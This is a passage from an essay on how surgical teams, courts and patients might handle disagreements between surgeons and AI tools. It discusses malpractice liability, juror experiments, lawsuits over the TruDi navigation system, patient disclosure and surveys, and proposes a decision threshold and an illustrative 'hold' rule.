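Berz limits her article to software that analyses data to support medical decisions, and excludes generative AI and "robotic tools requiring surgical supervision". An overlay that only colours a video is arguably within her scope, because the surgeon still holds the instruments and decides what to do. A planning tool built on a language model would fall outside it.

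Her requirements for approval, endorsement and records carry over to surgery fairly easily. The expectation that a clinician will question the AI's reasoning is harder to carry over. The surgeon has time to question it in the clinic, and can check the anatomy instead in the clip case. In the bleeding variant there is time for neither, but the law already judges conduct by the circumstances. A surgeon who clipped the vessel could explain afterwards that the patient was losing blood and there was no safer way to stop the bleeding.

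Her framework fits least well when the machine moves the instruments. A surgeon supervising such a robot may never make a separate decision to follow its advice. The dispute would then be about whether using the robot was reasonable, whether the surgeon could have stopped it in time, and whether the product was defective.

### Does liability push surgeons towards standard care?

In 2019, the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen gave an early warning about how malpractice law might affect medical AI. As Tobia and colleagues summarise it, courts favour standard care, so a physician who accepts an AI's recommendation to depart from it takes a greater legal risk. The legally safest course is to give standard treatment whatever the AI recommends. AI that personalises treatment would then be of little use, because physicians would be afraid to follow it when its advice differed from standard care.

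Tobia and colleagues tested whether potential jurors think this way. In March 2020, about 2,000 American adults read one of four versions of a case about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or five times as much. The physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. The analysis covered the 1,356 participants who passed comprehension checks.

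Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023–24 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians stood in for the experts that German courts appoint. The table gives the average ratings. (The paper prints the physicians' rating for the third row as 60.07, clearly a misprint for 6.07.)

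| Dose given, and the AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, as advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, against advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

American adults in 2020 rated a physician who followed the AI's advice to give a nonstandard dose above one who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose. Ratings based only on standard care would have favored the second physician. In the later samples, the difference between the two physicians was small. Tobia and colleagues conclude that jurors consider both whether the care was standard and whether the physician followed the AI, and that malpractice law may even encourage physicians to use AI.

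In 2020, among physicians who gave the same dose, those who acted in line with the AI's advice were rated 1.22 points higher, whichever dose they gave. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by only 0.68. In the 2023 American sample, the same differences were 0.42 and 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues present this as a successful replication, and the four physicians ranked in the same order, but the benefit of following the AI was only about a third as large. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that this benefit would grow as AI became more common, but these figures don't show an increase.

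Verdicts are hard to predict from these ratings. Nearly all are above the midpoint of 4, so on average people thought even a physician who rejected the AI's advice and harmed the patient could have been reasonable. Real jurors also hear from experts and discuss the case with each other. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded many participants, including almost half of the Americans, and acknowledge that a single cancer case may not represent other kinds of medicine.

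It isn't obvious which row of the table applies to the surgeon in the clip case, because standard care depends on how well the ducts were exposed. If they were poorly exposed, stopping was standard care and the surgeon rejected advice to follow it, which is the combination participants rated worst. If the surgeon had already achieved the critical view, clipping was standard care and the warning recommended something extra, so the second row would apply.

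### Experiments about missed findings

Radiology experiments are closer to the clip case, because the physician and the AI disagree about what an image shows. Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, summarise a study by Bernstein and colleagues of a hypothetical lawsuit over a missed diagnosis. Potential jurors blamed the radiologist more when the AI had found the abnormality, but telling them about the AI's accuracy reduced that blame.

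The second result matters for surgeons who use an overlay with many false alarms. A jury will hear about the one correct warning that the surgeon rejected. Unless someone also tells them about the 70 or so false ones, the surgeon's decision will look much more reckless than it was.

To test whether the way a radiologist uses AI affects blame, a 2026 study randomly assigned nearly 300 mock jurors to two groups (Radiology Business, *Medical malpractice and AI*). In the scenario, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible injury (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Jurors sided with the patient less often when the workflow involved two readings of the scan instead of one.

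The radiologist was wrong and the patient was harmed in both versions, so jurors seem to give some credit for a careful process. A surgeon who identifies the duct before seeing the overlay, and looks again after a warning, might get the same credit. That is a guess, because none of these experiments had a surgeon as the defendant. There is a risk that hospitals will add a second look because it impresses juries, whether or not it prevents injuries.

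### Claims about AI-assisted navigation

The best-known real claims concern TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, announced that the software would use machine learning. A Reuters investigation, republished as Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found that the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in roughly three years before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since. The reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025, and most allege that the system misled surgeons about where their instruments were.

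The same surgeon operated on Erin Ralph in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023, and both had strokes afterward. Their lawsuits claim that a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain, was damaged and that TruDi's AI contributed. Fernihough's suit also alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence linking the AI to any injury. Reuters couldn't verify the claims, and both suits were ongoing when it published in February 2026. HarrisMartin's *Texas Appeals Court Denies Petition for Pre-Suit Deposition in Device Case* reports that a court refused Ralph's request to question Acclarent before suing, a procedural ruling that decided nothing about the device.

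The rise in reports is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the AI caused injuries. Surgeons may have used TruDi in more operations, and publicity can lead to more reports. The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail, may count an incident more than once, and can't be used alone to assign blame.

The recalls are firmer evidence that the system could show the wrong position. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) reports that one version of the software showed the tip of a curette (a scraping instrument) in the wrong place. The notice lists possible results including a leak of the fluid around the brain and damage to the base of the skull. The FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change". A recall in October 2025, described in RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026* (2025), covered 1,198 adapters that could make the system less accurate than specified.

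Neither recall notice mentions AI. The 2023 recall concerned a curette, whereas Ralph and Fernihough had operations to widen the sinus opening with a balloon. So the recalls show that navigation errors happened or could happen, but they don't establish what went wrong in these two operations.

These suits allege that the surgeon believed the AI, so the cases do not really involve a disagreement between the two. Ralph's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If that is true, a rule for settling disagreements would not have helped, because the surgeon had no reason to question the system.

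### What hospitals and manufacturers may owe

A hospital is normally liable for the negligence of the surgeons it employs. But Berz points out that AI systems are not employees, so this liability doesn't easily extend to the software's mistakes. The patient would usually have to show that the hospital itself did something wrong, such as buying a system without checking that it works on local patients, failing to train surgeons in its limits, or choosing an unreasonable warning threshold.

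The 2023 TruDi recall notice told customers to stop using the curette with the system until they had installed new software, and to pass the warning on to everyone who needed it. A surgeon who never received the warning could hardly be expected to know that the tip was in the wrong place. If the hospital had received the notice and not passed it on, it would have a hard time blaming the surgeon.

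Suing a manufacturer is also difficult, because even a validated AI will sometimes be wrong, so one missed duct doesn't prove that the product is defective. Berz suggests that patients could use data on repeated, similar failures to show that the manufacturer should have known about the risk. Companies and hospitals hold most of these data. According to Reuters, the FDA received at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on its list of AI devices, but only about 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

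Prior testing may also protect patients less than they assume. Tuoi Tre News reports that most AI devices entering the American market don't have to be tested on patients, because manufacturers can cite an earlier device that has no AI. It also describes research that linked 60 authorised AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of authorisation.

Insurance and contracts will partly determine who pays. In AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Nicholson Price, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, advises physicians to ask their malpractice insurers how they cover the use of AI and to push for proper vetting before a hospital buys it.

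### Blame for a system the surgeon could not check

Critics worry that surgeons will be blamed for errors in software they could not assess. Many surgeons seem to expect this. In the focus groups described in *Surgeons' perspectives on liability for the use of artificial intelligence*, 11 European and seven American surgeons accepted responsibility for using AI and doubted that manufacturers would be liable. In the Journal of Hospital Ethics (2026), Jones and Bramstedt go further and call "Responsible AI" a misnomer, because the surgeon bears the ultimate responsibility for safe surgery.

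It is reasonable to hold surgeons responsible for what they do with an AI's output, but much less so for faults they couldn't have detected. In the clip case, the surgeon can respond sensibly to the warning without knowing how the software works, by looking at the duct from another angle or taking an X-ray. If they do neither and cut the main duct, the AI's opacity is a weak defence, because they could have checked the patient's anatomy directly.

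The case against blaming the surgeon is much stronger for navigation systems. A surgeon uses such a system because the instrument's position is hard to see, so telling them afterwards that they should have relied on their eyes may demand something they could not have done. Surgeons can compare the display with a known landmark at the start of the operation and stop if something looks wrong. But if the display is plausible and the error appears only near an artery, most of the responsibility should lie with whoever designed, tested and maintained the system.

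The surgeon is also hard to blame in the bleeding variant, whichever way they decide, because they have to respond within seconds to a warning whose reliability in bleeding patients nobody has properly measured. A hospital that installs the software without deciding what surgeons should do in this situation leaves them to take a risk it could have considered in advance.

Sometimes nobody will be able to establish whether the design, the settings or the surgeon caused an injury. Berz suggests that where this happens regularly, a no-fault scheme limited to certain kinds of harm may work better than extending negligence law. Patients would receive compensation without proving who was to blame. Such a scheme would still have to require hospitals and manufacturers to report what happened, because they would have less reason to investigate an error that no court would examine.

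## The patient's part in the disagreement

A patient receives compensation only after she has been injured. Before the operation, she could settle the disagreement herself, hear about it and take it into account, or agree in advance what should happen if one arises. The woman in the planning variant can do all of these. In the clip case and the bleeding variant, the patient is under anaesthetic, so the team can rely only on what she told them beforehand.

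### Choosing a treatment and judging the evidence

If a disagreement is really about values, the patient has the best claim to settle it, because the values that matter are hers. *When Intuition Meets the Algorithm*, a review of AI in orthopaedics, takes this view. It says that AI can help show which treatment suits a patient, but that the patient then chooses according to her quality of life, expectations and work.

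Berz raises the main objection, that patients cannot reasonably be asked to "arbitrate between rival epistemic authorities" when they aren't equipped to assess either one. This is convincing on questions of fact. If the surgeon estimates the woman's risk of a serious complication at 8% and the AI model estimates it at 20%, she can't tell which figure is more accurate, because she doesn't know how well the model is calibrated at this hospital or which facts about her it received.

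But she may not need to know. The highest risk she should accept depends on how bad a complication would be for her, compared with the attacks she expects to have if she keeps her gallbladder:

**Highest acceptable risk = burden of the expected attacks ÷ burden of a serious complication**

| How she sees a serious complication | Highest acceptable risk | If the surgeon's 8% is right | If the AI's 20% is right |
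|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as bad as the attacks | 33% | Operate | Operate |
| 10 times as bad | 10% | Operate | Don't operate |
| 25 times as bad | 4% | Don't operate | Don't operate |

Only the middle row requires anyone to find out whose estimate is better, and the answer should come from the surgeon, a colleague or the hospital's records. In the other two rows, the patient's choice follows from her values whichever estimate is right.

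For simplicity, the calculation assumes that surgery ends the attacks and ignores the chance that waiting leads to an emergency operation. Few people could state such a ratio, but the surgeon can find out roughly which row the patient is in by asking whether she would still want the operation if the risk were one in five, and whether she would refuse it even at one in twelve.

Some disagreements depend on the surgeon rather than on the facts about the patient or her values. *Balancing Objectivity and Humanity* describes a patient who sees two surgeons. Both get the same score from the same risk tool, but only one offers surgery. The surgeons might differ in skill, scheduling, fear of litigation or willingness to take on high-risk patients. If reasons like these lead the woman's surgeon to depart from the AI's advice, she should know so that she can ask to see someone else.

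Patients in interview studies make a similar distinction between judging the evidence and choosing the treatment. *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* reports interviews with 24 Dutch and German heart patients about AI advice on implanting a defibrillator, a device that corrects dangerous heart rhythms with a shock. Participants thought doctors should assess the AI's reliability, and wanted the cardiologist and the patient to make the final decision. Not all of them trusted doctors completely. One woman, who doubted that all her past treatments had been necessary, wanted an AI "to counter the doctor's convictions a little bit".

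*Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from 2020–21 with 20 patients and 11 cardiologists about software for ruling out narrowed heart arteries. One patient said the doctor should have the final say when the algorithm advises against a test, but also that final responsibility for the decision lies with the patient. The two statements are compatible if the doctor decides how much weight the AI's output deserves and the patient decides what to do about it. Only three of the 20 patients said final responsibility was theirs, while 11 thought the clinician should be fully responsible.

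The same interviews suggest why patients would be poor judges of the AI's accuracy. A couple of patients said they would trust it more if its result matched how ill they felt. Ten patients and seven cardiologists worried that people with symptoms would want a scan even if the AI's result indicated that disease was unlikely. A wish for reassurance isn't evidence that the AI is wrong, and it would be a weak reason for a risky operation. Wanting a scan isn't necessarily a mistake, though, since reassurance has some value, and four of the cardiologists stressed accommodating such wishes.

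Surgeons may also use the patient's choice to protect themselves. A surgeon who gives the woman two conflicting figures and tells her it is up to her has passed on the responsibility without giving her what she needs to decide. The surgeon still owes her a recommendation and an explanation of why the figures differ.

### Whether the surgeon must disclose the disagreement

English law requires doctors to explain the alternatives, any uncertainty about the diagnosis or outcome, and material risks, which Berz describes as those a reasonable person would consider significant. Berz thinks patients are entitled to know when an AI plays a meaningful part in their care, especially if it largely replaces professional judgement or makes up for a lack of expertise. She suggests telling the patient about conflicting recommendations as one way to reach a joint decision, but doesn't call it a duty.

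In the planning variant, though, a duty to disclose could follow from the ordinary rule about risks, because the surgeon and the AI disagree about the size of a material risk. If the score is well calibrated at that hospital and the surgeon mentions only the 8%, the woman lacks information most people would want. Failing to disclose a material risk can be negligent if the patient would otherwise have chosen differently.

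This argument depends on the quality of the score. If the surgeon discovers that someone entered the wrong blood result, the 20% is no guide to the patient's risk, and the surgeon only has to correct it. According to Berz, a doctor may have to disclose, as a material risk, that an AI is known to perform badly in a group the patient belongs to, but may have no such duty if nobody has tested it in that group. The exception for untested groups seems too lenient when the surgeon is relying on the AI's figure. An elderly woman with heart disease would probably want to know that the developers had tested the model mainly on younger, healthier people.

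Patients seem to want this kind of openness, though they may dislike what they learn. In the survey in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 31 of 42 participants thought it important for a clinician to explain how an AI result had led to a decision. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the protocol for a study of AI in facial surgery, summarises earlier experiments in which patients reacted badly both when nobody disclosed that AI was used and when the AI and the clinician gave conflicting recommendations.

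A patient may react badly to hearing that the surgeon and the AI disagree, which is a reason to explain the disagreement carefully but a weak reason to hide it. "The computer thinks you shouldn't have this operation" would frighten many people without informing them. It would be more useful to tell the patient that the surgeon expects about 8 in 100 patients like her to have a serious complication, that a score based on past patients gives 20 in 100, and why the surgeon thinks the score is too high. Berz warns that too much detail about models and error margins can obscure the decision, and this explanation doesn't need any.

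Some patients may want to hear less. *Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma* (Parsons, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with 13 Americans who had this aggressive brain cancer, 14 caregivers and 15 neurosurgeons, conducted between February and October 2025. They were asked about a model that predicts survival and is meant to inform surgical decisions. All three groups thought it could help patients and surgeons talk about treatment, but some patients and caregivers feared that its predictions could confuse people or take away their hope. Before giving a patient a figure, a surgeon can ask how much she wants to know.

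After an operation the patient no longer has a treatment to choose, so the reasons for disclosure change. If the surgeon in the clip case checks the duct, finds the warning was false and finishes safely, a line in the notes is probably enough. Telling every such patient about the false warning would cause a lot of worry for little benefit. If the surgeon ignored the warning and cut the main duct, the patient should be told about the warning as well as the injury, because otherwise she can't understand what happened to her.

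### What she can agree to in advance

The patient's values hardly matter at first in the clip case, because the dispute is about anatomy and few patients would object to a short check. The surgeon can still tell her beforehand that the team may take an X-ray with dye or call in a colleague.

The patient's values matter more if the check leaves the surgeon unsure. Leaving part of the gallbladder behind protects the bile duct, but she might have symptoms again. Someone who dreads another attack could choose differently from someone who mainly fears a major injury. The surgeon can't ask her once she is asleep, so this is the change of plan to discuss in the clinic.

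The patient should agree to a change of plan if the anatomy is still uncertain after a check, rather than whenever the AI gives a warning. This applies whether the doubt began with the AI or with the surgeon. On the invented figures used earlier for the clip case, the AI would give 1,040 warnings in 10,000 operations, and 45 would be correct. If every patient had agreed to a partial removal whenever a warning appeared, and the surgeons had acted on this, 995 patients would have kept part of their gallbladder for no benefit.

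Such an agreement allows the surgeon to do a partial removal but doesn't require one if the X-ray clearly shows the cystic duct. A patient might go further and insist that nobody cut while the screen is red. A surgeon could reasonably accept this for a stable patient, since it only requires a pause. Accepting it for every situation would be dangerous, because the patient might bleed while the team waited for the red patch to disappear. A patient also can't require the surgeon to clip a duct the surgeon believes is the wrong one.

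The case is simpler when a patient refuses the software altogether. Berz lists an informed refusal among the acceptable reasons for not using a recommended tool. One participant in the cardiovascular focus groups wanted to decide before any machine was used on them, "even if it's 100% accurate". A patient who feels this way about an overlay should hear what it is for and what is known about its benefits, and the surgeon can then leave it off.

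In the bleeding variant, the surgeon has no time to consult anything the patient said about the AI, and her agreement to the operation presumably covers clipping a torn artery. But if the team uses an overlay that nobody has properly tested during bleeding, the surgeon can be honest with her beforehand about not relying on it in an emergency. It would be unfair to ask her to choose a rule for that moment, because the choice depends on technical evidence that even the surgeon may not have.

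### Surveys on who should prevail

The surveys that asked this question most directly are several years old. *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* (McLennan, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) reports an October 2019 survey of 844 students in their first days at two Munich universities. The students rated their agreement with separate statements about what should happen if a physician and a "well-tested and accurate AI algorithm" differed over treatment. *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow* (Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 229 patients awaiting scans in Cologne, who were asked between February and May 2020 whose decision should be followed in a disagreement. *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice* (Giavina-Bianchi, Amaro and Machado, 2024) reports a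 survey of physicians at a São Paulo hospital, who were asked two versions of the question in August and September 2022. One version assumed that the AI and physicians were equally accurate, the other that the AI was more accurate.

| Respondents and disagreement | Follow the physician | Follow the AI | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich students, treatment | 82.5% | 8.4% | 30.5% let the patient choose |
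| Cologne patients, diagnosis | 66.8% | 2.6% | 24.5% undecided, 6.1% no answer |
| Cologne patients, treatment | 63.8% | 3.5% | 32.8% undecided or no answer |
| São Paulo physicians, equal accuracy | 44.4% | 0.6% | 53.1% get a third opinion |
| São Paulo physicians, AI more accurate | 18.1% | 11.3% | 67.5% get a third opinion |

The Munich figures add up to more than 100% because students could agree with several statements. At least 94 of them agreed both that the physician's judgement should be followed and that the patient should choose. They may have been confused, or meant that the physician's view should prevail over the AI's but not over the patient's. The other two surveys didn't offer the patient's choice as an answer.

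The answers in São Paulo depended heavily on the wording. Support for the physician fell by more than half once the question said the AI was more accurate, although few respondents were then willing to follow the AI without another opinion. Only 2.4% of invited physicians took part, so the percentages may not represent even that hospital's physicians. But the same people answered both versions, so the drop was not caused by a difference in who responded.

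The Cologne question included no information about the AI's accuracy. The patients had more confidence in physicians than in AI to make an accurate diagnosis (an average of 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.27), so many may have chosen the side they expected to be right. But this can't be the whole explanation, because they rated AI higher than physicians at planning treatment according to the latest science and still overwhelmingly preferred the physician's treatment decision.

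More recent surveys suggest that patients want someone to check the AI's advice, but few reject it outright. *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness* reports an online survey, conducted in November and December 2025, of 110 men whose prostate cancer was being monitored rather than treated. Their median trust was 8 out of 10 for urologists and 6 for AI. If an AI recommended treatment, five would reject the advice outright and none would accept it without verification. In the World Endoscopy Organization's survey, *Endoscopist and Patients' Values and Preferences on Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy*, 92.3% of patients wanted the endoscopist to remain responsible for decisions, and 27.8% believed that AI could outperform an experienced endoscopist.

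Evidence from surgical patients is thinner. *The OR black box in urology* found that 55.2% of urology patients were confident in AI-assisted surgery, and that confidence was higher for simple steps (63.5%) than for complex ones (53.9%). These figures measure confidence in the technology, not whom patients would want the team to follow in a dispute. Parsons and colleagues did ask their participants how disagreements between the neurosurgeon and the model should be handled, and plan to publish the answers separately.

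In *Artificial intelligence in ophthalmology*, a survey of eye surgeons, trainees and medical students, 77–79% of respondents followed the AI when it advised against surgery. When the AI recommended surgery and the clinician advised against it, 91% sided with the clinician. The survey describes this as asymmetric trust, but the majority chose not to operate in both cases, so respondents may have cared more about avoiding a needless operation than about who gave the advice. That preference would favour the AI in the planning variant. But avoiding surgery isn't always the cautious choice, because the woman could return with a more dangerous attack.

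### What preferences can justify

A patient's preference can decide which of several acceptable treatments she gets, even if most people would choose differently. Survey results have less authority. They give hospitals a good reason to keep a named clinician responsible and to tell patients about AI, because patients who feel deceived may refuse care they need. But surveys can't show whether the surgeon or the AI has identified a duct or estimated a risk correctly. The two-thirds of Cologne patients who preferred the physician's diagnosis had no special knowledge of how accurate either side was, and most people would probably answer differently if they learned that one side was usually wrong.

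A patient who prefers a physician to an AI has not given the surgeon permission to ignore a warning. She can want her surgeon to make the decision and still expect the surgeon to take an X-ray first. None of these surveys asked patients whether a surgeon should check a warning before deciding, which is much closer to the choice the surgeon faces in the clip case.

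## Decision rules for a surgical team

A hospital can settle in advance when a surgeon must check a warning, and who decides if the check leaves doubt. Such a rule is a decision hierarchy. It can't simply name a winner, because the surgeon, the AI and the patient each know things the others don't. The right response to a disagreement depends on four questions:

1. How long can the patient safely wait?
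2. How bad would each possible mistake be, and could the team undo it?
3. Has anyone shown that the AI is accurate on this question, for patients like this one?
4. Do the surgeon and the AI differ over a fact, or over what matters to the patient?

The question about time comes first, because a team with only seconds can't investigate the others. The hospital should answer the question about accuracy before anyone operates, by listing the tools and the kinds of patient for which a warning counts. *Governance Framework for Safe and Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery* (Hassan, Coert and colleagues, 2026) offers a starting point, with 19 items that an expert panel agreed on after a review of 80 articles. The fourth question shows where to look for an answer, because more evidence can establish which duct is in the clip applier but not how much risk a patient should accept.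 The seriousness of the possible mistakes determines how probable a danger has to be before the team acts, and a simple formula shows how.

### When a warning justifies acting

Let *p* be the probability of danger, given everything the team knows so far. If the team acts on a warning and there was no danger, it has wasted *c*. If it ignores the warning and the danger was real, the patient suffers *H*, the extra harm compared with having acted. On average, acting costs (1 − *p*) × *c* and ignoring the warning costs *p* × *H*. Acting is better when the first is smaller than the second, which works out as:

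***p* > *c*/(*c* + *H*)**

This is the action threshold. It matches the Learned Hand formula from negligence law, except that Hand's *L* is the whole harm, while *H* leaves out the cost of the precaution.

In the earlier invented example, the chance of real danger was 13% when the AI warned and the surgeon saw nothing wrong. Suppose ignoring a real danger is 50 times as bad as pausing needlessly. The threshold is then 1/51, or about 2%, so the surgeon should pause, even though the warning is probably false. Now suppose the proposed response is converting to open surgery, which means a large cut, more pain and a slower recovery. If ignoring a real danger is only five times as bad as converting needlessly, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%, so the warning alone doesn't justify converting.

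The conclusion about converting could easily change. If *H* were seven times the cost, the threshold would be 12.5%, and the 13% chance of danger after the warning would just exceed it. The surgeon can also pause to gather more evidence before deciding whether to convert. If a second surgeon with the same invented error rates also sees danger, and her errors are independent of the first surgeon's, the chance rises to 68%, and converting becomes much easier to justify.

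The clip case is less clear. The structure is rarely the main duct, so a disputed warning means only a 1.4% chance of danger. That is above the 1% threshold used earlier, which assumed that an injury is 100 times as bad as the check and that the check always works. If the check worked only half the time, the threshold would double to 2%, and the pause would no longer be worthwhile.

A quicker check avoids most of this problem. Suppose the full pause takes five minutes, a second look from another angle takes one, and the harm from each delay is proportional to its length. If the injury is 100 times as bad as the full pause, it is 500 times as bad as the second look. About 14 of every 1,000 disputed warnings would be real, and taking a second look every time would be worthwhile if it caught more than two of those 14.

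### Alarm fatigue

At the 5% rate of unsafe anatomy that produced the 13% figure, 1,000 operations would include about 104 pauses for disputed warnings, and 13 or 14 of those warnings would be correct. With *H* at 50 times the harm of a pause, the pauses are worthwhile. The 90 or so needless ones would do about 90 units of harm, while the checks would prevent about 675 units if they caught every real danger.

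Pausing might not seem worthwhile to a surgeon. At the lower rate in the clip case, a surgeon who removes a hundred gallbladders a year would pause for about ten disputed warnings a year but meet a real danger only about once in seven years, after about 70 needless pauses. People who hear many false alarms tend to respond slowly or not at all, a problem familiar from intensive care, where it is called alarm fatigue. The surgeon might still stop, but only glance at the duct for two seconds before carrying on.

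The formula leaves out this effect because it treats every warning separately, whereas each false alarm can make the next warning less useful. A less sensitive setting may therefore protect more patients. Suppose, in the example with 5% unsafe anatomy, the developer lowers the AI's sensitivity from 90% to 70%, which raises its specificity from 90% to 98%. Pauses would fall from 104 to about 29, while the real dangers among them would fall only from 13.5 to 10.5. If alarm fatigue meant that teams properly checked fewer than 78% of warnings at the old setting but all of them at the new one, the new setting would catch more real dangers.

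Surgeons have asked for something similar. In interviews for *The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room*, one said that a system showing too much irrelevant information could be "a distraction more often than not". Another wanted to see the overlay only when the software was at least 90% confident. That threshold makes sense for green "go" zones, where the dangerous mistake is to mark an unsafe area as safe. It would be a bad rule for red zones. If the confidence figure were a true probability of danger, the screen would hide every warning between 2% and 90%, even though each would justify a pause. Other participants suggested an intermediate yellow zone that tells the surgeon to slow down, which fits these probabilities better.

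The rule should also apply only at the irreversible step, when the surgeon is about to clip or cut a structure shown in red. The counts above are based on one judgement per operation, but software that analyses live video has thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. Red areas are also normal in the picture, since the main duct is always nearby.

### Why a hold and not a command

A hold stops the surgeon from taking an irreversible step until someone has checked. A command would order a different step, such as converting or leaving part of the gallbladder behind. A hospital might let an AI trigger a hold but not issue a command, because the two have different thresholds. A needless hold does little harm, so a small chance of danger justifies it. Ordering a conversion requires more certainty than a disputed warning usually provides, because a needless one harms the patient.

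A command also requires more information than a hold. To justify a hold, the AI only has to detect that something may be wrong. To choose the best alternative, it would need information that an overlay that recognises ducts doesn't have: how often this surgeon performs partial removals, whether a colleague is available and what the patient agreed to.

A hold is also a command to stop, and in the bleeding variant it could be the most harmful command available. The software should therefore never lock the instruments, and the surgeon must be able to end a hold at once by saying that the patient can't wait. Some surgeons may say this too readily, which is one reason to review these cases afterwards.

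The AI shouldn't be able to lift a hold either. In the invented example, when the surgeon was worried and the AI gave no warning, the chance of danger was still 8%, well above the 2% threshold, so a surgeon's worry should trigger a hold by itself.

The formula does not limit commands to humans. If trials showed that patients did better when surgeons followed an AI's disputed recommendations to convert, there would no longer be a statistical case against letting the AI order a conversion. Ordering a reluctant or unpractised surgeon to perform an operation would still cause problems.

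### Rules that already let juniors stop an operation

Surgical teams already accept holds from people with less authority than the surgeon. Under the Joint Commission's protocol for American hospitals, the team doesn't start an operation until it has resolved any questions about the patient, the procedure or the site. TeamSTEPPS, a US government training programme, teaches staff to repeat a safety concern if no one responds the first time. It also encourages anyone to stop the work over a serious safety breach.

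The swab count is a closer precedent. Nurses count the swabs and instruments before the surgeon closes the wound. If one is missing, the team searches for it and may take an X-ray, however sure the surgeon is that nothing remains inside. The missing swab may be in a bin, or someone may have miscounted, but the search is still worthwhile because leaving a swab in a patient is so harmful. A wrong count only starts a search, and the surgeon decides how to respond to what the team finds.

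The team can recount swabs to find a mistake, but it can't repeat the AI's reasoning behind a red patch. A nurse who voices a concern can also say what she saw, and because nurses rarely interrupt a surgeon about anatomy, her interruption probably means more than a warning from software that gives false alarms in one safe operation out of ten.

Junior staff often keep quiet because they don't want to contradict a senior surgeon. A warning on the screen could make it easier for them to speak up. A participant in the SMART-OR interviews said that if a surgeon asks a trainee to dissect in a red zone, "that becomes an automatic discussion point". A nurse can point out that the screen is red without claiming to know the anatomy better than the surgeon.

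### An illustrative rule

The rule below is untested. It assumes that the hospital has measured the AI's performance on its own patients and named the surgeons who can be called.

1. The surgeon commits to an answer before seeing the AI's.
2. If the two differ, or anyone on the team is worried, the surgeon takes no irreversible step. This is the hold.
3. If waiting would endanger the patient, the surgeon says so and acts on their own judgement, after trying any quick measure that would make waiting safe.
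4. Otherwise, the team looks for an ordinary error, such as a smeared lens, a wrong blood result, or a kind of patient on whom the hospital hasn't tested the AI.
5. If the dispute is about a fact, the team looks for new evidence, starting with the cheapest check. If doubt remains, the surgeon calls the colleague on the rota, who gives an opinion before hearing anyone else's.
6. If the dispute is about values, the patient chooses among the acceptable options. If she is under anaesthetic, the team follows what she agreed to beforehand.
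7. The surgeon decides. To go ahead with the disputed step, they must name a finding that answers the doubt. Feeling sure isn't enough. If they have no such finding, they choose a safer option.
8. The team records the disagreement, the reason for the decision and what it found.

The surgeon keeps the final say over what to do, but not over whether to check when there is time.

The surgeon is about to clip a structure and says "cystic duct", but the overlay turns red and a nurse calls the hold. The patient is stable, so the surgeon leaves the clip open, has the lens wiped and looks at the structure from the front and the back. If the overlay is still red, the team takes an X-ray with dye. If the X-ray clearly shows that the structure is the cystic duct, the surgeon says so and closes the clip, even if the overlay is still red. If it shows that the structure is the main duct, the surgeon removes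 the clip applier and dissects further.

The harder outcome is an unclear X-ray. Suppose the surgeon calls the colleague, and she also thinks the structure may be the main duct. On the figures used earlier, and leaving out the inconclusive X-ray, the chance of danger is about 17%, almost exactly the threshold for converting. The formula therefore doesn't settle whether to convert or dissect further, and the surgeon must decide based on the inflammation and their own experience. The rule does exclude clipping the structure at this point. Partial removal is another way to protect the main duct, if the patient agreed to it.

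In the planning variant, the team has days to decide, so the hold does almost no harm. It only postpones the final decision about the operation. The surgeon wrote down an 8% risk of complications before the score of 20% appeared. Someone checks the data and how well the score has predicted complications at this hospital. The surgeon also asks the woman how much risk she would accept, since her answer may make the dispute irrelevant.

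If her answer lies between 8% and 20%, the dispute matters and a colleague may help. But the seventh step fits badly here, because no single finding can show that a risk is 8% and not 20% in the way that an X-ray can identify a duct. If the score has a good local record and the surgeon can't name a fact it left out, the surgeon should base the recommendation on 20%. The woman can still choose the operation after hearing why.

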